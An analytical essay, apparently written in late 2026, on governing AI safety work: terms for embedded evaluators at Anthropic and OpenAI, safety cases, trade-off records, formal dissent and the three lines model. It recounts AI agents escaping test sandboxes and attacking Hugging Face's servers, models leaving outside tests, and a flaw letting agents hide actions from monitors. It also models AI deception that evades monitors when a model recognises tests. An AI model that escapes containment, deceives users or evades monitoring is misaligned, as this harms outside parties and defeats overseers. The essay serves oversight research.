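Sometimes an assessor needs a fact but not the document that contains it. For example, someone judging how easy a model is to monitor may need to know how much it can reason before it writes anything. The company could answer in a signed statement, or let the assessor measure this by giving the model problems to solve without written reasoning. Either way, the company could keep the architecture secret. A signed statement is little use, though, if the assessor's task is to check whether the company's statements are true.

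### What embedded assessors can see and publish

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its internal models, data or staff. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for them are more generous than those outside testers used to get. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing and treated anything they produced with an unreleased model as confidential.

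METR had already tried some better arrangements. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted text, and METR's published review discussed both the redactions and the report's argument. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

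On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public without revealing the redacted text, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

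A month later OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, another research organisation. Apollo's agreement is the best documented. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out what Apollo's team of six will do during four months at OpenAI. The team will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. It will study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when employees use the models, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

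*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out an important omission from them: none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with METR, Goodfire and Transluce |
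|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Access like that of Anthropic's risk teams, without the architecture | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | METR: checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire: model internals during training |
| Data | Internal records, except customer data and privileged documents | Relevant training data, test results and monitoring records, some of which OpenAI may withhold | METR: transcripts and monitoring records from the same run. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests after training |
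| Staff | Anthropic encourages all staff to share information | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers and engineers responsible for the work, as each assessment needs |
| Internal messages | CNA mentions internal systems but not messages | No Slack | No Slack |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | Confidential information |
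| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports, which can explain how redactions affect the conclusions | Public findings, though Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The rules about staff are the strictest part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. If an employee who isn't on the approved list brings up confidential matters, Apollo has to stop the discussion and go through OpenAI, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Apollo can publish what approved staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that a grader had been broken for a month. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

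This protects OpenAI from having a rumour published as a finding. However, an engineer who isn't on the list can't raise a confidential concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out, and after the October dismissals few are likely to try. Von Arx values interviews because employees point out what assessors are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

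Critics also pointed to Sam Altman's promise in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Korbak called this an overpromise that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily, but agreed that they fell short of Altman's promise. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

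Ahmad's reply addresses how deep an assessor's access goes, but the critics mostly object to how little it covers. With deep access to one training run, an assessor can test a claim about that run very well. But an assessor might hear through Slack or casual conversations about a problem that nobody had thought to include in the agreement.

In December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about how broad the agreed access was. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). The published terms promise access to "selected" models and "relevant" data without saying who selects the models or which stages of training count,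 so they don't settle the disagreement. Future agreements should list the models and stages before the assessors start work, in a confidential annex if necessary.

Anthropic's terms are clearly better for METR, but the agreement has weaknesses. Astra shows that a model's architecture can affect how well people can monitor it, and Anthropic won't share its architecture. Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said the six would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would inevitably leave some unread. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, and Krell answered that banks get whole teams of them. He still preferred having the six to nobody.

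Both companies also choose their own assessors. Anthropic's evaluators must be independent of the company, for example by not holding its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR accepts no payment for these reviews, although companies give it access and free use of their models (METR's *Featured Research* discloses both). OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says payment never depends on the results. Assessors also face pressure because the company decides whom to invite back.

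Assessors with restricted access can still find serious faults. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its monitoring system. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a way for the company's Codex coding agents to escape security restrictions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups hadn't verified this.

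OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose the redactions independently. This arrangement was good for finding faults but poor for showing outsiders how safe the system was.

### The Hugging Face attack as a problem of ownership

Testing dangerous abilities also conflicts with containment, as Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents showed. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get information for a task. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

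A test like this involves at least three jobs: deciding that it is worth running, vouching for the sandbox, and answering the alerts. Neither the Associated Press nor the Journal's reporters identified the people who held these jobs in July, or said whether they worked for the same manager. If they had different managers, each could reasonably have believed that another was handling the danger. For example, the person running the test would trust the sandbox, and the person in charge of the sandbox would expect the monitoring staff to notice an escape.

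After the attack, OpenAI paused some training and made some of these responsibilities explicit. Under its September guidelines, the managers of a training run are accountable for any incident, and urgent alerts go to safety, security and research staff. But the guidelines mainly cover training runs, and a company also needs someone responsible for each of the three jobs in evaluations, including those run by an outside partner.

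After the attack, OpenAI also had to deal with outside investigators, which it hadn't planned for. Korbak did part of this work under rules that, according to the researchers' letter, OpenAI was still writing. Companies rehearse restoring their servers after an attack, and they could just as easily decide in advance who will talk to investigators and what company staff may hand over.

### Similar failures in outside tests

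On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents, both at organisations testing its models. The UK's AI Security Institute had switched off a model's cyber safeguards and allowed live internet access so that the agents would work under conditions close to a real attacker's. The institute identified 19 events in which models went outside the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another company's models. The testers had named several systems as out of bounds but hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which the institute thinks may have contributed.

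The evaluation began on July 25. The institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI on August 3. The quick containment suggests that someone had clear authority to stop the test. Noticing the activity and telling OpenAI took much longer, and each of those tasks also needs an owner and a deadline.

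The other incident happened at Irregular, a security company. Its test was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but someone had misconfigured it, and a model attacked a real website whose name happened to match a fictional target. ITPro traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations at Irregular. The three developers had separate security teams but relied on the same supplier's environment, so better security inside any of them might not have helped prevent this common-cause failure.

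OpenAI said it would review how it identifies risky outside tests, agrees on their scope, and assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also review isolation, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how partners report incidents. These are sensible subjects, but the list doesn't cover who will decide when the evaluators want a realistic test and the security team wants a closed one.

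A simple rule could settle most cases before anyone has to argue about them.

| | No route to the internet | Live internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | The evaluation lead can approve the test | The evaluation and security leads both have to approve it |
| Safeguards off | Both leads have to approve it, after someone has tried every known route out | Forbidden, unless a senior manager makes an exception and a person watches throughout |

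The AI Security Institute's test belonged in the bottom right corner, and the testers knew it. If Irregular's test ran with the safeguards off, as such tests usually do, it belonged in the bottom left according to the partner's description but was actually in the bottom right. The two leads would have approved it in good faith if they had relied on that description. Someone therefore has to try the routes before signing, even if the environment comes from a reputable supplier.

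### What the workable arrangements cost

Companies can reduce these conflicts by giving different assessors different levels of access, as Anthropic does. Assessors in its lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the top tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

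This lets a company start with a group it doesn't know well, and limits the damage if that group is careless. But an assessor hoping to move to a higher tier has a reason to soften its criticism. The company could publish its criteria for promotion, such as the group's technical record and how it stores confidential files, and leave the decision to someone whose work the assessor hasn't reviewed.

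Secure rooms let assessors read material they can't take away. METR and Redwood's researchers were accompanied and used OpenAI-issued laptops that never left the building. This works for small visits. If each researcher had needed a separate escort, the 16 working days would have taken 32 days of OpenAI staff time. With one escort per person, Apollo's six people over four months would take about 510 days, or more than two full-time employees for a year. For a long visit, recording what the assessors open would take less staff time than escorting them. The record would also help to clear them if something leaked. The assessors still can't use their own tools or easily consult colleagues elsewhere, so the same work takes them longer.

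A disclosure officer needs a salary, and engineers have to spend time finding and explaining documents. The officer's incentives are a bigger problem. People will blame the officer for a leak but will rarely notice a needless refusal, so a cautious officer will refuse too many requests. To counter this, the company could publish how many requests it received and refused, and let assessors say which refusals weakened their conclusions. Apollo already has a similar right for redactions and for statements that OpenAI won't confirm.

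Joint approval by the security and evaluation leads will delay some tests. If a test can't start until someone has checked the sandbox, its results may arrive after the gate they were meant to inform, and evaluators will be tempted to run an easier test that needs only one approval. The company can avoid some of this by keeping one permanently isolated facility for tests without safeguards and checking it on a schedule, so that new tests don't each need their own inspection. But a single facility is also a single point of failure, as Irregular's customers learned, so people who didn't build it should check it.

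Isolation also makes the tests less realistic. The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access partly so that they could find and download their own tools. A closed facility could hold local copies of public software collections, which would give agents most of those tools without internet access. But someone would have to keep the copies up to date, and a capable model might notice that the rest of the internet was missing and conclude that it was being tested.

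## Putting the trade-offs in front of the person who decides

Testing a dangerous model in a closed facility is safer than giving it internet access, but the model may be more likely to recognize that it is being tested. The security team knows about the safety benefit, and the evaluators know about the drawback. If either team decides alone, the person who later approves the release may never learn that the company made a trade-off.

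The following example is invented. A company's alignment team proposes a change to training. On the company's tests, the model deceives the user in 4 percent of tasks, and the change cuts this to 1 percent. The monitoring team then finds that its monitor catches 70 percent of the deception, down from 90 percent. The company cares most about the deception that nobody notices:

undetected deception = deception rate × (1 − catch rate)

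Before the change, undetected deception occurs in 4 percent × 0.1, or 0.4 percent of tasks. Afterwards it occurs in 1 percent × 0.3, or 0.3 percent, a small improvement. But if the model behaves better only because it recognises the tests, and its true rate of deception in ordinary work is 2 percent, undetected deception rises to 2 percent × 0.3, or 0.6 percent.

The monitor now misses three times as large a share of the deception, so the deception rate has to fall by two-thirds to keep the amount of missed deception the same. The change is therefore worth making only if the true rate is below about 1.33 percent, and neither team has measured the true rate. The behaviour evaluation team is responsible for measuring it, which would require counting how often the model deceives people when it doesn't recognise the test. The team would need the interpretability team's probes to identify those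 tests.

The monitoring team could make a rough estimate from its own records once some employees were using the new version. If the monitor catches 70 percent of deception in real work too, a true rate of 2 percent would produce confirmed cases in 1.4 percent of tasks, and a true rate of 1 percent in 0.7 percent. In 1,000 tasks that is 14 cases or 7, a difference that could be due to chance. In 10,000 tasks it is 140 or 70, which is enough to tell the two rates apart. But nobody will do this calculation if the monitoring team doesn't know that the alignment team is relying on the answer.

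### A written record of each trade-off

The easiest remedy is a one-page record. The team that wants a change describes what it improves, and each team whose check the change might weaken adds its own figures. A manager with authority over all these teams then accepts or rejects the trade-off.

| Entry | Who fills it in | The invented example |
|---|---|---|
| What the change strengthens | Alignment training team | Measured deception falls from 4 to 1 percent |
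| What it weakens | Monitoring team | The catch rate falls from 90 to 70 percent |
| Combined effect | Both teams | Undetected deception falls from 0.4 to 0.3 percent, if the tests are right |
| Missing number | Behaviour evaluation team | Deception rate when the model doesn't recognise the test |
| What would reverse the decision | Behaviour evaluation team | A true rate above 1.33 percent |
| Who accepted it, and until when | Manager over all three teams | A name, for this model only, until the next gate |

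Engineers already use two documents like this. One is the waiver, which records a requirement that a design doesn't meet and who accepted the shortfall. If the company required its monitor to catch 85 percent of deception, the alignment team would need a waiver for this change. Without that requirement, the team wouldn't need one, and a waiver wouldn't have to record what the company gained in return.

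In a trade study, engineers compare several designs on measures such as weight, cost and reliability. They often multiply each score by the importance of that measure and add up the results. A trade study of this training change would compare it with alternatives, such as a milder penalty for deception. But a trade study usually ends with a preferred design, and nobody has to sign to accept the remaining risk. The one-page record combines the comparison from a trade study with the signature from a waiver.

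Adding up weighted scores can also mislead, because people who want a particular design can adjust the weights until it scores highest. Deception and monitoring don't need weights, since both affect the same outcome and their effects can be multiplied. Secrecy and outside inspection have no common unit, so it is better to show the manager the two effects separately than to combine them into one score.

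Filling in the page might take an hour, and measuring the effect on another team's check might take a few days. A company that changes its training many times a week can't do both for every change. It could require the page only when a change affects what graders see, how long the model reasons, or anything else on a list the other teams have drawn up.

Changes too small to need a record could still add up. Five changes that each lower the catch rate by four points would take it from 90 to 70 percent. So the monitoring team should also measure its catch rate at fixed points in training and compare it with the rate at the start of the run.

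Records can also go unreviewed for years, as many of NASA's waivers for the shuttle did. To prevent this, the record in the example expires at the next gate.

### A shared safety case

Each record covers one change, but a decision to continue a run or release a model depends on all the changes and checks together. A safety case combines them in one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, and someone else reviews it before it goes to the people who decide. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965.

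A safety case has four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the model must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument explains why the model meets the objective, and the evidence supports the argument. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and how much further training it may have before the company needs a new case.

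*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described four kinds of argument for a model's safety. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) applied similar reasoning to models that hide their goals and abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned a series of sketches of safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time, with an emphasis on loss of control.

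Trade-offs between checks matter more as companies move beyond inability arguments, which can rest mainly on capability evaluations. Once a model is clearly capable of serious harm, the company has to argue that its controls work and that the model is trustworthy. Different teams produce the evidence for these two claims, and one team's work can weaken the other's evidence.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI set out guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. They cover technical safeguards, operations, and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover staff use or release. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among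 the processes it had introduced and said that at each stage it evaluates whether its combined protections are sufficient. The combined protections in the invented example should be evaluated the same way, because each team's figure looks acceptable alone.

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* includes an outline of the guidelines, which also cover audits, the ability to undo changes, and the risk that remains after all the safeguards. He thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubted they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would help in the example, because the deception the monitor catches is evidence of how often the model tries to deceive.

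To expose trade-offs, a safety case needs to name an owner for each claim and note what else the claim depends on. Four of the claims for the training change might look like this.

| Claim | Owner | Evidence | Also depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The model deceives users in at most 1 percent of tasks | Head of behaviour evaluation | Deception tests | D |
| B. The monitor catches at least 70 percent of deception | Head of monitoring | The same deception tests | D |
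| C. Undetected deception affects at most 0.3 percent of tasks | Person who assembles the case | Claims A and B | D |
| D. The model behaves in ordinary work as it does in tests | Head of behaviour evaluation, with interpretability's help | None yet | Nothing else listed |

Claims A and B both come from one set of tests, so they aren't separate reasons for confidence. If the model recognises those tests, both figures could be wrong. The person deciding doesn't need to know much about interpretability to see that three claims depend on a fourth that has no evidence.

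The four claims that Apollo is testing at OpenAI also depend on one another. According to Mowshowitz, one is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and another is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If that reasoning is not detectable, an assessor could find no attempts and wrongly conclude that there were none.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticised a related fault in AI safety cases. In one published framework, the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack rested on evidence alone, with no argument for why that evidence was enough. A company would make the same mistake if it inferred, without further argument, that a model that deceives in 1 percent of tests also deceives in 1 percent of tasks.

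Keeping a case up to date takes a lot of staff time. If a case has 30 claims and each takes its owner two days to check at each of three gates, the checks take 180 working days in total. When something changes, the person who assembles the case also has to tell the owners of claims that depend on it, or those owners will be working from old figures.

It is also hard to tell when a safety case has expired. In December 2026 OpenAI proposed basing capability thresholds on perplexity (how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity can't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company that reopened its safety case only when a model crossed such a threshold would miss the training change in the example, which makes the model harder to monitor but no more capable.

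### Advocacy and paperwork

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In September 2006 a British Nimrod, a military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod not long before, working with the defence ministry's project team.

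Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government's inquiry, called the safety case a lamentable job in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). It missed the probable cause of the fire, fuel leaking near a very hot air pipe. He found that the work became a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

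An AI company that has released ten models without a disaster could easily assume that the eleventh won't cause one either. According to IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines recommend considering safety cases in the performance reviews of the managers in charge of a training run. This would give those managers a reason to take the safety case seriously, but also to make it look finished.

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who advised the Columbia board, argued in 2011 that even careful people, when asked to show that a system is safe, tend to look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. She recommended that analysts look for ways the system could be dangerous. In the invented example, someone arguing for the change would naturally start with the fall from 4 to 1 percent, while someone looking for danger would start with the deception that the monitor no longer catches.

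Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people close to the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to change how people thought about them. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise this because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. Even so, a second document seems worth having if someone other than the safety case's author writes it.

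Buhl and colleagues also reply that a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and that an explicit argument is easier to attack than a pile of test results. This is true, but the Nimrod's explicit argument did little good when the adviser didn't read it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They add that practitioners mostly consider them effective, though many practitioners write safety cases for a living and so may not be the best judges.

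Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped METR study the Hugging Face attack, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that AI developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence, from the first design decisions until the system is retired. They compare this with aircraft engines, whose safety depends on decisions made throughout development as well as on the final tests. Starting early would make it easier to change a bad design. However, a manager with a deadline can start early and still look only for evidence that the system is safe, so someone with no stake in the deadline also has to look for flaws in the case.

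### A reviewer paid to attack the case

Anthropic tried this in October 2025, when it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, mainly Claude Opus 4. The company concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that a misaligned model's actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic published two reviews with the report. Its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, wrote one, and METR wrote the other. Both broadly agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning. Publishing the reviews separately was a good choice, because a joint report might have hidden disagreements behind vaguer wording that everyone could accept.

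Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so the published reviews came about five months too late to inform its release. By then, Anthropic had also released newer models. The company treated the report as practice for later reports, which was reasonable, but a review meant to influence a release has to be finished before the company decides whether to release the model.

For the training change, a good reviewer would start from the break-even figure of 1.33 percent and ask for evidence that could show the true rate is higher. If the true rate is 1 percent, the evaluators would need about 6,700 tests that the model doesn't recognise to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it is below 1.33 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false result. The reviewer would also question the monitor's catch rate, because if it is really 60 percent, the change brings no gain even if the deception tests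 are perfectly accurate.

A reviewer therefore needs computing time and the right to run tests, as well as a copy of the case. A reviewer who gets only a few days, as Apollo did with GPT-6 Astra, may be able to say little more than that the evidence is weak. To avoid repeating what happened with QinetiQ, the company could require reviewers to list what they read, tested and couldn't check, and to send their report to the person deciding without letting the people who wrote the case edit it.

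An internal reviewer's pay should not depend on the release date or on how many objections they raise, because paying per objection will fill the report with trivial ones. An outside reviewer like METR is more independent but has to learn how the company's systems work. Using both takes more time, so it may be best to do so only for the most capable models.

Another weakness is that people can tell when someone is criticizing only because it is their job. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues reported in 2001 that groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when one played devil's advocate. Companies should therefore also make use of people who object without being asked.

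### Dissent that somebody has to answer

At NASA, someone who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or file a formal dissent. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and a more senior manager decides and records why. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal to the next level, and eventually to NASA's administrator. The two officials who opposed the Discovery launch in 2006 were among the agency's most senior, but junior engineers can use the process too.

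Having both sides write down the facts they agree on may be the most useful step. In the example, the head of monitoring could file a dissent against accepting a catch rate of 70 percent, and the alignment team would answer that deception had fallen by three-quarters. To agree on the facts, both would have to admit that nobody knew how the model behaved when it didn't suspect it was being tested. The senior manager would read this before deciding. But the head of monitoring can't dissent from a training change they don't know about, so this process works much better alongside the written record.

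An email to an executive is a weaker protection. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported that two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols.

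The employees were anonymous, although the reporters saw the messages, and better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. But the executives had evidently weighed a check against a release date, and nothing in the account suggests that the employees could have appealed. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. Under NASA's process, employees who disagreed with one of those decisions could have appealed to Altman and then perhaps to the board's safety committee.

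The pre-mortems in OpenAI's September guidelines can bring out objections, but a pre-mortem alone doesn't oblige anyone to answer them. A company could also require a written answer to each objection before the run starts, and let the person who raised it appeal.

Staff also need to know that they won't lose their jobs for appealing. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote to three of its oversight bodies, including the board committee and the Safety Advisory Group, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. They wrote that if conduct considered normal a month earlier could now get people dismissed, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals. But somebody who helps write safety cases and feels insecure in their job will probably write them more cautiously.

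Formal dissent takes little staff time unless people use it often. Each case might occupy several senior people for a day and delay a run for longer. A team that has lost an argument could file dissents to gain time, so the company should set a short deadline for each level, perhaps two working days. If nobody dissents for a year, managers should find out whether everyone really agreed.

### Someone whose job is to connect the teams

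These procedures need someone to keep the records, update the safety case and notice when a team has been left out. A July 2026 memo from OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the company's safety teams under Mia Glaese. Chen wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). A shared manager can settle a trade-off between two teams quickly, but if she does so in a private meeting, the people above her know no more about it than if one team had decided alone.

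An integrator, in Lawrence and Lorsch's sense, prepares a decision but doesn't make it. The integrator attends the meetings where staff plan training changes, asks every affected team for figures from before and after, and does the multiplication. They then give the person deciding a page listing the options, the missing numbers and any dissent. In the invented example, the integrator would be the first to see that the 1 percent and 70 percent figures belong in the same calculation.

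OpenAI has given parts of this job to groups. Its original Preparedness Framework, which Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, assigned one dedicated team to run evaluations and "synthesize reports". In the 2025 version, OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as cross-functional. Such a committee can bring together people who know about different risks, but its members have departments to run, so someone else has to collect the figures and chase the missing ones.

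A job like the integrator's is easy to cut, because no team's own measure gets worse when it goes. Constantin counted Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, although OpenAI says the team still exists. A company could protect the job by requiring the integrator's signature on every safety case, so that a release can't go ahead while the post is vacant.

One senior integrator with two analysts would probably be enough for a large company, at least at first. They need to be good enough at the technical work to tell when a team's figure doesn't support its claim. A company with ten safety staff could have one of them do the job half-time, keeping the one-page records but dropping most of the other paperwork.

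The integrator can also obscure trade-offs. An integrator who dislikes conflict or needs to get a release approved might summarise the example as "undetected deception falls slightly" and leave out the doubt about the tests. The teams that supplied the figures should therefore see the page before the decision-maker does, and be able to attach a correction that the integrator can't remove.

That person could adopt the training change, reject it, or wait for the evaluators to find the missing number. They could also send the model back for more training, as OpenAI planned to do with the base model of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Adopting the change lowers undetected deception by 0.1 percentage points if the tests are right, but raises it by 0.2 points if the true rate is 2 percent. If those are the only two possibilities, the change raises undetected deception on average when the chance that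 the true rate is 2 percent is above one in three. Without evidence that the model fails to recognise the tests, it would be hard to justify putting that chance below one in three, so it is better to wait.

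## Checking whether the structure works

If the manager in that example adopted the training change without waiting, the company's organisation chart would still show an evaluation team, a monitoring team and a safety committee, and its published safety policy would still describe them. A board member, regulator or outside reader therefore needs to know what these groups did the last time a check got in the way of something the company wanted.

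### Owners, overseers and auditors

Many companies in other industries organise this kind of scrutiny with the three lines model, which became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It divides the work among people who own a risk, people who oversee it and people who audit it. In a bank, for example, the managers of a trading desk own the risk of losing money. A risk department advises them, monitors their trades and objects when they risk too much. Internal auditors check whether all this works and report to the board. Unlike the other two groups, the auditors are not part of management.

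In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) suggested how AI companies could use the model. The owners would be the managers who build the AI, starting with the senior researcher in charge of a project or the manager in charge of a product. An executive such as the chief technology officer would be ultimately responsible. A chief risk officer would report to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee.

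The specialist teams are harder to place, because most of them do some work that makes them owners and some that makes them overseers.

| Team | Work as an owner | Work as an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Building probes that reward a model during training | Searching a trained model for hidden faults |
| Evaluation | Writing tests that trainers use to improve the model | Testing a model before a release decision |
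| Security | Running the sandboxes and guarding the weights | Setting security rules and trying to break other teams' sandboxes |

If trainers use the evaluators' tests to improve a model, the evaluators have helped build the model they are judging. The same is true of an interpretability team whose probes supplied the training rewards. Builders and checkers are hardest to separate in security, because checking a sandbox takes the same knowledge as running one, and the engineers who have that knowledge probably built it. A large company can have one security group run the sandboxes and another attack them.

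None of these teams is an internal audit function, even though AI researchers often talk about auditing models. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does work similar to an auditor's, but a team like that is part of management unless it reports to the board.

Since OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026, one vice-president has been in charge of both research and safety, and therefore of both the people who own the risks and the people who oversee how they are managed. The three lines model doesn't forbid this arrangement, but the arrangement makes an independent auditor more important.

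### What banks learned about the model

Schuett reviewed criticism of the three lines of defense model, much of which comes from banking. In 2015, Arndorfer and Minto identified four weaknesses. Banks often rewarded the people responsible for a risk for making money rather than for limiting the risk. Overseers worked so closely with profit-seeking staff that they could adopt the same attitude to risk, and they often lacked the skill to challenge those staff. The quality of audits depended on the individual auditors.

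Other critics said the model was slow and expensive, and that it gave people a false sense of security because each group could assume another was in charge. Overseers might also not realise they saw only what the owners chose to show them.

Schuett replied that these problems deserve attention but don't discredit the model as a whole, and that its supporters have improved it over the years. Arndorfer and Minto proposed adding a fourth line, made up of external auditors and government supervisors. Others answered that more lines would make the model too complicated. Schuett's reply works well against complaints about unskilled or badly paid overseers, since a company can hire better ones, but less well against the false sense of security, because a model that looks better run will reassure people even more.

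He found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The closest evidence is about internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing risk.

AI companies probably have less trouble finding skilled overseers than banks did, because many of their safety staff are excellent researchers. But overseers' closeness to the people they oversee may be a worse problem than it was at banks when both groups share a manager and a release date. The model is still an easy way to find jobs that nobody has been assigned, though a finished list isn't evidence that people are doing those jobs.

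### Internal audit

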